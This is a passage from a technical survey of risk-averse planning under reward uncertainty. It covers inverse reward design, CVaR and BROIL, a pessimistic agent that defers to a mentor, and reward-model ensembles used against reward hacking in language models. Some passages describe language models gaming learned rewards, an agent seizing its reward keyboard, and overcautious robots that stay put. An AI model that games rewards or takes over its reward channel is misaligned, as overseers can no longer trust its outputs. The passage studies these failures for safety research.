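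In another experiment, each new batch contained features that had been zero in all the earlier ones, as lava would be. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. While it was still very unsure, the total reward of its risk-averse plans varied about half as much across the posterior as that of plans based on the mean. However, the robot's feature list already included the new features, so the experiment corresponds to the Lavaland version with a lava indicator, not to the harder versions without one. The simulated person again knew the true reward.

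Until the robot was nearly sure of the reward, its safe routes earned much less than the average-based ones, and in some cases it stayed near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The same problem arises in the pot of gold example, but here the robot can miss the goal it was sent to reach.

### Related work in 2026

*RDA* (2026) addresses the related forward problem of finding a reward function that trains an agent to follow a given instruction, such as a text or a video. The problem explicitly includes the environment, so a reward found this way could come with a record of where it was tested. IRD needs such a record and cannot reconstruct it from the reward alone.

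Like IRD, *IR³* (2026) infers a reward, but it starts from behavior instead of a designed reward. To detect reward hacking, it compares a language model before and after RLHF and infers a reward that would explain the change. This also involves a normalizing constant, here a sum over all possible responses, which *IR³* cancels by contrasting the two models. The inferred reward describes what the training made the model pursue, whereas IRD tries to recover what the designer meant.

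Like IRD, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is unknown and that the proxy only approximates it. But the agent in its model optimizes the proxy directly. The paper also assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the agent's environment. In IRD, the proxy depends on the environment the designer had in mind, and the robot uses that dependence to decide which weights to doubt.

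## Planning for bad cases across the possible rewards

Inverse reward design can restore the robot's uncertainty about the vase, but how the robot acts on that uncertainty depends on its planning rule. Researchers have proposed several rules that favor plans whose bad cases are tolerable. The rules differ in how small p must be before the robot takes the shortcut. Most of them also depend on which outcome counts as zero.

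All the rules start from V(π, R), the total reward that plan π earns on average if R is the true reward. This average covers only chance events in the environment, such as a wheel slipping. Each plan therefore has one score for each possible reward, and a risk-averse rule gives extra weight to the low scores. A robot that plans this way will still accept a favorable bet on a die with known payoffs, because the rule penalizes only uncertainty about the reward.

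### The rules applied to the vase

The simplest rule chooses the plan with the best worst case:

maximize over π: min V(π, R), over the rewards R in a sample from the posterior.

Under this rule, the robot goes around the shelf for any p above 0, as long as its sample includes the bad case. With ten sampled rewards and p = 0.1, there is a 35% chance that none of them assigns value to the vase, in which case the robot cuts through. With 100 samples, the chance is about 0.003%.

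Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst case separately at each step of a route ξ:

maximize over ξ: Σₜ min w · φ(sₜ), over the sampled weights w,

where sₜ is the state at step t. This is more conservative, because it can assume a different reward at every step. Take the robot that can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, a batch worth 50 whichever item the person prefers. Judged as a whole, the batch scores 50 in the worst case. Judged item by item, each paperclip scores 0 because the person may want only staples, and each staple scores 0 because the person may want only paperclips. The batch then scores 0, the same as making nothing, so the step-by-step rule gives no credit for hedging.

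The step-by-step rule is easier to plan with, however. For a given sample, each state has a single lowest reward, so the robot solves an ordinary MDP with those rewards and behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of them. Judging whole routes requires a different method, such as linear programming.

Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

score = E[V(π, R)] − c × Var[V(π, R)].

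The shortcut has a variance of 100p(1 − p), or 9 at p = 0.1. With c = 1 it scores 1 − 9 = −8, and the robot takes it only if p is below about 0.018. With c = 0.1 and p = 0.1, the shortcut scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the robot takes it. Variance has squared units, so the effect of c depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes no one's preferences, but with c still at 0.1, the shortcut then scores 10 − 90 = −80.

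Penalizing variance also penalizes good surprises. Suppose the vase is either junk or, with probability 0.1, so ugly that breaking it makes the shortcut worth 22 instead of 2. Cutting through is better than going round in both cases, but with c = 1 its score is the mean minus the variance, 4 − 36 = −32, so the robot goes round. Liampas points out that with a high enough c, an agent might choose an action it is certain is harmful. In the grid worlds, though, Liampas compared c = 1 and c = 100 with planning for the worst case at each step over 10 and 100 sampled rewards, and c = 1 gave the best combination of low regret and low variance.

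Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it equals the mean, and as α shrinks toward 0 it approaches the worst case. If p is below α, the worst fraction contains all the cases in which the human values the vase and some in which it is junk. The shortcut then scores

(−8p + 2(α − p)) / α = 2 − 10p/α,

so the robot cuts through only if p is below 0.2α. With α = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

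Under minimax regret, the robot chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Going round has a regret of 2 if the vase is junk, because the robot wastes time. Cutting through has a regret of 8 if the human values the vase. Since 2 is smaller than 8, the robot goes round for any p above 0. If it can randomize, it can lower its largest expected regret to 1.6 by cutting through one time in five, which gives the same expected regret under either reward.

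### The reference point

So far, going round has been worth 0 under both rewards. This did not matter for a robot that averages, because adding a constant to one possible reward does not change its choice. The constant also doesn't affect how a person with that reward behaves, so we cannot learn it by watching people's choices. But a worst-case planner compares a score under one reward with a score under another, so the constant can change the result.

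Suppose the robot measures rewards relative to taking the shortcut. The shortcut is then worth 0 under both rewards, and going round is worth −2 if the vase is junk and +8 if the human values it. Under each reward, the human still prefers the same route by the same margin. But going round now has the lower worst case, −2 against 0, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the shortcut and breaks the vase.

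| Rule | Cuts through, if going round counts as 0 | Cuts through, if cutting through counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | p < 0.2 | p < 0.2 |
| Worst case | only if p = 0 | p < 1 |
| Mean minus variance, c = 1 | p < 0.018 | p < 0.92 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | p < 0.02 | p < 0.92 |
| Minimax regret | only if p = 0 | only if p = 0 |

Adding a constant to one of the rewards does not change the plan that minimax regret chooses, because each plan is compared with the best plan for the same reward and the constant cancels. The choice does depend on the relative scale of the rewards. If the reward that values the vase is divided by five, the largest regret is 1.6 for cutting through and 2 for going round, so the robot cuts through.

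Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the general pattern in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design*. Under the worst-case rule, an option that scores zero beats an alternative unless that alternative scores higher under every reward in the sample. They conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they tried three different ones.

One baseline was the initial state. If its features all count as zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when the possible rewards differ strongly about everything else. Another was the average feature counts from the training environment, which make the robot fall back on behavior similar to what it did there. The last was the logarithm of a sum over all possible routes, log Σ exp(w · φ(ξ)), computed separately for each w. Subtracting it roughly corrects for how much reward is available under w, so the robot looks for routes that compare well with the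 alternatives under every sampled reward.

Before the main Lavaland experiment, they compared these options on its side-effect and reward-hacking versions to find the best planner. The training feature counts worked best. They attributed this to the test maps resembling the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like those it had taken in training. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

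Taking the worst case at each step instead of over the whole route made an even bigger difference and was much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the limited sample explains this. Judging whole routes works well only if a single sampled reward is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, whereas the step-by-step rule can take the worst value for lava from one sample and the worst value for grass from another. Suppose a route passes three fragile objects, each of which the owner values with probability 0.1, independently. With ten sampled rewards, the chance that at least one assigns value to all three objects is about 1%, while the chance that each object is assigned value in at least one sample is about 28%. On this explanation, the step-by-step rule did better partly because its extra pessimism made up for a poor approximation of the posterior.

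Much of the conservatism therefore comes from the reference point. A designer who sets the initial state as zero makes staying put the robot's default, which is not always safe. In the earlier example where the vase is already sliding off the shelf, catching it is worth −2 relative to doing nothing if the vase is junk, and +8 if the human values it. A worst-case robot that counts doing nothing as zero lets the vase fall unless it is certain that the human values it.

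### Balancing the average against the worst cases

How cautious a robot should be depends on its job, according to Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot can worry less about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Their method, called BROIL, lets the user set the balance. It maximizes

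λ × E[V(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[V(π, R)],

where λ = 1 gives the mean and λ = 0 gives pure CVaR. With going round as zero and p = α = 0.1, the shortcut scores λ − 8(1 − λ), so the robot spares the vase unless λ is above 8/9.

Brown and colleagues preferred CVaR to value at risk, which is the score at the edge of the worst fraction and doesn't reflect how bad the scores beyond it are. If p = 0.04 and the worst fraction is 5%, the shortcut has a value at risk of 2, even if the vase is worth a million. Value at risk is also NP-hard to optimize, so nobody knows an efficient general method. BROIL avoids this difficulty because a plan's reward is linear in its expected visits to each state. For an MDP with finitely many states and known dynamics, the problem becomes a linear program solvable in polynomial time. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) derives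 a version for continuous states and unknown dynamics.

In one experiment, a factory must decide when to replace parts in an aging machine. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and this risk grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and planned for the worst 1%. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the last of the machine's four stages of aging and sometimes in the two stages before that. Policies with λ between 0 and 1 gave up a little average reward for a large improvement in the bad cases. The cautious choice here is to intervene, because the planner is unsure how much doing nothing will cost.

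The other experiment shows the effect of the reference point. A robot saw one demonstration in a grid of red and white cells, where each color carried an unknown penalty. The demonstrator kept to white cells, but the demonstration did not cover a corner where the shortest way out crossed red. Brown and colleagues planned twice with the same 2,000 rewards drawn from the posterior, both times for the worst 5% with λ = 0. When they used the reward itself, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a high penalty and the detour crossed more of them. When they used the reward minus what the demonstrator would have received, the robot avoided red entirely.

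BROIL beat a risk-neutral method and a worst-case method on both average reward and CVaR. Brown and colleagues measured both across the robot's own posterior, so the result shows that BROIL plans well under a given set of beliefs, not that the beliefs are right. They also state that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitive idea of safety.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

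Cohen and Hutter (2020) do give a guarantee in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, although for an idealized agent that nobody could build. The agent is unsure about its whole environment, including how the environment produces rewards. It selects world-models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If the robot's only models were "junk" with probability 0.9 and "valued" with probability 0.1, any β below 0.9 would drop the second model, and the robot would cut through.

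The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and calculates the mentor's expected value under them. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

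Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor picks, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c compares it with another model that the proof constructs. This second model matches the true one until E happens, and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can separate the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the second model is always in the agent's set, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers.

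The proof requires the true environment to be among the agent's models, and the model class must also include the version in which E ends all reward, but no one has to describe E or even recognize it. Real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, which ensures that the agent's worst-case value drops to zero only finitely often. The necessary β can also be very close to 1. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that w can be much larger if the agent first watches the mentor for a long time, but this does not raise c. The agent is intractable in general, and its performance results hold only in the limit.

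A rich model class also includes worlds in which E brings the highest possible reward forever. The agent is cautious because it takes the minimum across worlds, so those worlds don't raise its estimate of E, and because the reward scale has a fixed floor, which gives disaster a definite value.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an agent whose operator enters rewards at a keyboard. The agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number typed or the operator's satisfaction. Taking over the keyboard increases the reward only if the reward is the number typed, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities should assign little value to doing so. They say such reassuring arguments need more rigor before anyone relies on them.

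### Learning which actions are safe

In practice, the posterior has to come from data. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) train many neural networks to predict rewards from the same examples. The networks' predictions are similar on familiar inputs but often differ on new ones, so together they act as a rough posterior. The planner repeatedly draws N networks and improves its policy against the average of the k lowest rewards. This "k-of-N" rule approximates CVaR with α = k/N as N grows. In the vase example, if going round the vase has a reward of zero, 1-of-20 gives a threshold of about 0.011, close to the 0.01 that CVaR gives with α = 0.05.

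In the first task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly, 0 for naming it incorrectly, or a guaranteed 0.25 for asking for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed it pictures of clothing and letters. Policies based on a single network asked for help with clothing less than 2% of the time. The 1-of-20 policy did so 29% of the time when it planned for all the images together, and 89% when it planned for each image separately. With letters, it asked for help 6% and 68% of the time, respectively, and many of the letters it tried to name looked like digits. On familiar digits, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help less than 2% of the time, and all the policies were at least 96.9% accurate.

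Joint and separate planning differ in much the same way as planning over whole routes and over single steps. Joint planning finds reward functions that are bad on average over thousands of images, but these may be quite favorable for a particular image of a boot, whereas separate planning finds the worst rewards for that image.

Other tasks had no option that was always safe. In one, naming a higher digit earned more reward if correct and lost more if wrong, with the amounts set so that blind guessing earned the same average reward for every digit. When shown clothing instead of a digit, the more risk-averse policies chose lower digits. When the researchers added a help option that was only sometimes available, these policies used it when they could and otherwise chose low digits.

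The last task was a simple driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, where the penalty for hitting one increased with speed. In testing, they also appeared on the road. Risk-neutral policies almost always drove at full speed, whereas risk-averse ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalized the collision penalty from the roadside to the road, and the risk-averse planner took those networks into account.

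The help option acts as a learned reference point. All the networks train on the same numerical rewards, so their reward scales share a zero, and they all predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help. An earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), explains why they also make this prediction on new images. Training usually favors small weights, so the part of each network that predicts the help reward shrinks to a constant. The networks need enough data to learn this constant. With noisy rewards and only 1% of the digits, greater risk aversion did not lead the agent to ask for help more often, because the networks had not learned that help was reliable. The method also assumes that the agent knows the transition rule and can evaluate policies exactly, which limits it to small problems.

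### Objections to risk-averse planning

Risk aversion does not follow from reward uncertainty. At p = 0.1, a robot that uses CVaR with α = 0.1 gives up an average gain of 1 on every errand. If the true reward already reflects how much the owner would mind losing the vase, giving that loss extra weight counts it twice, and an owner who shared the robot's beliefs would tell it to cut through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that averaging ignores the uncertainty they had worked to obtain, but that does not show that the owner would want a different rule. Brown and colleagues let the user set the degree of risk aversion, implicitly accepting that it has to come from outside the posterior.

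A better defense is that the robot's probabilities may be wrong. CVaR equals the lowest average a plan could have under any revised posterior that multiplies no reward's probability by more than 1/α. With α = 0.1, the robot allows for p being ten times higher, which is why its threshold is ten times lower. This gives α a meaning, but it justifies the caution only by adding the assumption that the robot distrusts its own posterior. It also does not settle which reference point to use. Someone who distrusts the posterior could equally worry that the robot underestimates the chance that the vase is junk, and CVaR guards against that error when cutting through counts as zero.

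Risk-averse planners also avoid good novelties, such as the pot of gold in Lavaland. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Putting some weight on the mean helps when the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose an unfamiliar chest is worth 100 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise, and leaving it alone is worth 0. A robot using the worst-case rule or CVaR with α = 0.05 leaves it closed. A robot using BROIL with the same α opens it if λ is above about 0.01, and still spares the vase at p = 0.1 as long as λ is below 0.89. A wide range of λ therefore works well in both cases, but the range narrows as the possible loss from the chest grows, and someone still has to choose λ before knowing which cases the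 robot will meet.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cure a disease. They show that the agent can still outdo its mentor in a simple case. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads," which earns 1, and "tails," which earns 0.5, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit patterns that people overlook, if the evidence makes those patterns at least 99% certain. In the coin example, though, the mentor already picks heads half the time. If an event has no precedent, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably wait for the mentor to cause it first, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to zero over time.

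## Penalizing reward uncertainty in language models

A chatbot's reward model is a neural network trained on people's comparisons of answers. It provides a proxy reward that is learned rather than written by hand, and it can be badly wrong about answers unlike the ones people compared. Researchers have tried to reduce the effect of these errors by lowering an answer's score when its reward is uncertain. With several reward models, this is a form of risk-averse planning that treats each model as one possible reward.

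### Training against a learned reward

Developers train the reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one people prefer. A one-point gap means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

Developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself to maximize

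E[r(x, y)] − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities of π have moved from those of π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty on this change. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a small τ strongly favors high-scoring answers.

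A high score can come from a good answer or from an error in the reward model, and sampling more answers produces more of both. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) limits how much these errors can inflate the winning score in best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers. If the errors are bell-shaped around zero with variance v, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln N) on average. With v = 1, the limit is about 1.2 for two answers and 3.5 for 512.

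An inflated score does no harm by itself, because the highest-scoring answer may still be the best one. But true quality can fall if the errors are larger among unusual answers, which appear more often as more answers are sampled. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured such a fall in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and picked the answer that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a more difficult set of reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

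### Estimating the uncertainty

A standard reward model outputs one number and doesn't indicate how far to trust it. One remedy is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and see how much their scores differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. Scores ran from 1 to 20, and the median variance for a preferred answer was between 3.81 and 5.14, depending on the type of question.

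Much of that spread doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Comparisons show only the differences between scores, so each model's scores for all answers to a prompt can be shifted by a different constant. When Banerjee and colleagues instead measured the gap in score between the preferred and rejected answers, the mean variance fell from 4.22 to 2.37 on chat questions and from 4.71 to 0.09 on reasoning questions.

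These constants bring back the reference-point problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constants make an ensemble's minimum or median meaningless. They set a common zero by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

A Bayesian last layer makes it unnecessary to train several networks. It puts a bell-shaped distribution over the weights of the reward model's final layer, which gives each answer a mean score and a variance in a single pass. Hahami and colleagues favor this option but warn that the variance is useful only if it is large where the model is likely to be wrong. They argue that standard training makes this harder because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

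Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then measuring its error on a new answer. A large error suggests that the new answer is unlike those the network was trained on. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures unfamiliarity more directly, as the distance between an answer's features and the average features of the reference model's answers, relative to how much those features normally vary. That average resembles the training feature counts that worked best as a reference point in Lavaland.

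### Turning uncertainty into a lower score

Suppose five equally trusted reward models score three answers. Answer A gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. Answer B gets 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2. Answer C gets −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A has the highest mean, but one model scores it far lower than the other four do.

The pessimistic formula that Hahami and colleagues derive is

pessimistic score = −τ ln E[exp(−r/τ)],

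where the average runs over the possible rewards for one answer. The exponential gives low rewards extra weight. As τ grows, the score approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks toward 0, it approaches the minimum. If the possible rewards are bell-shaped, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. The formula therefore covers the three rules that Coste and colleagues had introduced for ensembles: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

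| Rule (τ = 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Minimum | −2.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.00 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| Pessimistic formula | −0.42 | 1.40 | −0.10 |
| Variance-weighted change | 0.30 | 3.60 | −3.90 |

The mean favors A and every other rule favors B, although the pessimistic formula also favors A once τ is above about 4.6. Subtracting the variance can penalize uncertainty too heavily. At τ = 0.1 it would give A a score of −18, although none of the five models scores A below −2.

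For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same τ here as in the training objective, so a developer has one fewer setting to choose. They acknowledge that the two uses have different purposes. In training, τ limits how far the language model moves from the reference model, and in the pessimistic formula it limits how wrong the reward estimates could be. Their case is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

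*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of several rewards in direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The shift in an answer's probability relative to the reference model implies a reward for that answer. Before taking the minimum, the method subtracts from each reward an average over answers in the data so that the rewards share a zero.

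### The reference model as the fallback

The robot at the shelf could fall back on going round, but a language model has to produce some answer, so its fallback is to answer as the reference model would. If every answer to a prompt had the same pessimistic score, training would not change the probabilities of those answers.

Banerjee and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of risk, which is the probability that training on noisy rewards produces a model no better than the reference model on the true reward. They do not subtract the variance from the score. Instead, they make it more costly to change the probability of an answer whose reward is uncertain. In the simplest case, the change in an answer's probability is proportional to

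(R − c) / σ²,

where R is the answer's estimated reward, σ² is its variance, and c is the average reward for that prompt, weighted toward the more reliable estimates. The last row of the table gives these values. A gains a little probability, B gains a lot, and C loses. If only A and B were available, A would gain, because its estimated reward is higher and probability could only move between the two.

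Banerjee and colleagues prove that, for small enough updates, no other quadratic limit on departure from the reference model has a lower risk. The proof assumes bell-shaped errors centered on the true reward, so it doesn't cover estimates that are consistently too high for some answers. The exact rule is impractical for whole passages of text because each passage has a tiny probability. The practical version combines the variance-weighted score with the usual KL limit. In a test with 16 candidate answers per prompt and a reference model that strongly favored some of them, the risk was 0.318 for ordinary training, 0.273 for the practical version and 0.234 for the exact rule.

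They then trained two open language models, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-7B, on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. An ensemble of twenty reward models supplied the rewards, and AlpacaFarm's own reward model, which was not used in training, stood in for the true reward. The table shows the risk at the tightest and loosest limits on how far the trained model could depart from the reference model.

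| Language model and limit | Ordinary training | Mean minus 0.1 × variance | Variance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, tightest | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-1.4B, loosest | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tightest | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, loosest | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.047 |

Subtracting a small multiple of the variance made almost no difference, and a larger multiple may not help. In a simulation with 50 possible answers, raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk from 0.169 to 0.291. Banerjee and colleagues link this to a difference between the methods. Subtracting the variance changes the score being maximized, whereas their method changes the penalty for moving in each direction.

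A method can lower the risk of doing worse than the reference without significantly raising the average reward. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained GPT-2 eighty times with an earlier form of the variance weighting and eighty times without it, then judged the results with a larger reward model. The weighting cut the risk from 0.29 to 0.05. The average reward did not differ significantly (0.34 with the weighting and 0.31 without it), so the lower risk came mainly from more consistent results across runs.

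The same paper reports lower risk for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, but those tests were easier because the reward noise was unbiased by construction. A large language model gave each answer a range of scores, the noisy rewards used in training came from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward.

Falling back on the reference model is only as safe as that model's answers. If it gives dangerous medical advice and the reward models disagree about how good a safer reply would be, a pessimistic rule may leave the dangerous advice in place. Similarly, a robot that maximizes worst-case reward and assigns zero reward to doing nothing does not catch the falling vase.

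### Picking the best of many answers

Yu and colleagues used their prediction-error penalty only to select answers, without retraining the language model. They trained the predictor on Llama's answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two test sets, including the harder math problems in MATH-500, differed from its training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at N = 512.

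| Test set | Reward score alone | Reward score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly eliminated the decline in accuracy at large N. Accuracy ended 1.5 points below its peak, compared with 7.7 points when using the reward score alone. The method in the last column is harder to interpret as caution about an uncertain reward, because it ignores the reward score and picks the answer with the lowest prediction error. This method worked best on the two harder sets, which suggests that the reward model did more harm than good there and that a typical answer was more likely to be correct.

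In one example, a long, wrong answer that left out the required final line had the highest reward score of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The penalty responded to the answer's format, which was unusual for GSM8K. An unusual format is useful evidence in this test, but it is weak evidence about whether the arithmetic is correct.

The predictor also has to reproduce the reward model's features well, but not too well. A larger predictor roughly halved the error in reproducing them, yet final accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for a simpler one. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger network reproducing the features of unusual answers too well, so its error no longer distinguished them from typical answers. Final accuracy also depends on which features the predictor learns. When it learned to copy a random network instead of the reward model, the best final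 accuracy was 74.9%.

### What the penalty discourages

Ensemble penalties discourage answers that score well under only some of the reward models, which is one way to avoid relying on a single reward. Prediction-error penalties discourage unfamiliar answers. The two penalties overlap because reward models tend to disagree more about answers unlike their training data.

Neither kind of penalty represents irreversibility. Suppose an assistant with access to a computer proposes deleting a folder to free up space. If all the reward models give the proposal the same high score, an ensemble penalty is zero whether or not a backup exists. A limerick about tax law could get a large penalty, even though the user can ignore it. The permanence of the deletion affects the score only if it influenced the human comparisons used to train the reward models, and then only through the mean reward.

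These formulas also leave out the value of waiting. Each one scores a finished answer with the current reward models. A clarifying question gets the score that the comparisons imply for such questions, with nothing added for what the assistant could learn from the reply.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble's variance doesn't reveal a mistake that all its members make. Suppose a fourth answer is a weak reply padded out into a neat list, and all five reward models give it a 3 because of the format. Its scores have zero variance, so its pessimistic score is also 3, well above B's.

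Eisenstein and colleagues found errors of this kind in real reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, using a different random seed for each copy, and then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. They diverged on answers selected for high scores, especially when they had been fine-tuned from different copies of T5.

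Eisenstein and colleagues got better summaries of Reddit posts with ensembles of five reward models than with a single one. For each post, they picked the highest-scoring of up to 64 candidates and measured how often a larger reward model preferred it to a summary from the reference model. The win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one original training run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had separate original training runs. Averaging the members' scores did about as well as the more conservative rules, and taking the minimum was generally worse.

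Reinforcement learning against the ensembles still produced strange answers. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness comparisons, but roughly half of the chatbot's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The individual reward models showed the same tendencies as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

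Earlier results from Coste and colleagues were more encouraging. They found that pessimistic ensembles reduced reward hacking, but they used synthetic preference labels. Evaluation can also miss the problem, since Eisenstein and colleagues detected some of the decline in quality only when they switched from a judge trained on the same comparisons to one that was not.

Afrin and Shihab explain why adding more models helps only up to a point. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

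σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If each reward model's error has variance σ² = 1 and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. Disagreement reflects only the part of the error that differs between models. If all five models score a list one point too high, their scores are the same as if the list really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

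One response is to make the ensemble more diverse, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with separate training runs. This takes a lot of compute, and their ensembles still shared errors. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, but Afrin and Shihab's tests were inconclusive about whether this helps.

Another response is to measure distance from the training data instead of disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended this, and Yu and colleagues later tried it for answer selection. It should catch unusual answers, but it may miss a change in how often an ordinary kind of answer appears. For example, a single list looks normal if 8% of the comparison data consists of lists. The KL penalty does increase with such a change, but only weakly. Going from 8% lists to 50% can produce a KL divergence of only about 0.6, whereas picking the best of 32 answers can produce one of up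 to 2.5.

Choosing a different pessimistic rule does not solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to select among 32 answers that a very small language model gave to each GSM8K problem. The selected answer was correct 10% of the time with the mean score and 10.8% with either the minimum or an uncertainty penalty, a difference well within the noise. Few of the candidates were correct, so the test could have missed a real advantage.

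The scores still need to be checked against some outside measure of quality. Math problems have known answers, which can reveal errors that all the reward models share. Few other tasks offer such a check, and another learned judge is a doubtful substitute. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge ranked highly tended to rank lower with the other.

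## Reading preferences from the state of the world

A robot that averages over its possible rewards spares the vase once p is above 0.2, so enough evidence that someone values the vase will lead the robot to spare it without any change to the planning rule. An intact vase can itself be that evidence, because if people have walked past it for months without breaking it, they probably took care not to. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turned this observation into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP).

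### Why an intact vase is evidence

In one example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. Her proxy reward gives points only for being at the door. But the vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room, which suggests she cares about it. If she didn't, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it. The carpet is less informative, because the room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it. If walking on the carpet left footprints, and there were none even though the shortest path crossed it, that would suggest she avoids walking on it.

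*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021), an article for general readers, compares inferring preferences from the state of the world to walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Visitors know at once that they shouldn't knock it down, although most have never seen one like it. Someone must have built it, and nobody would have put in that much effort without caring about the result.

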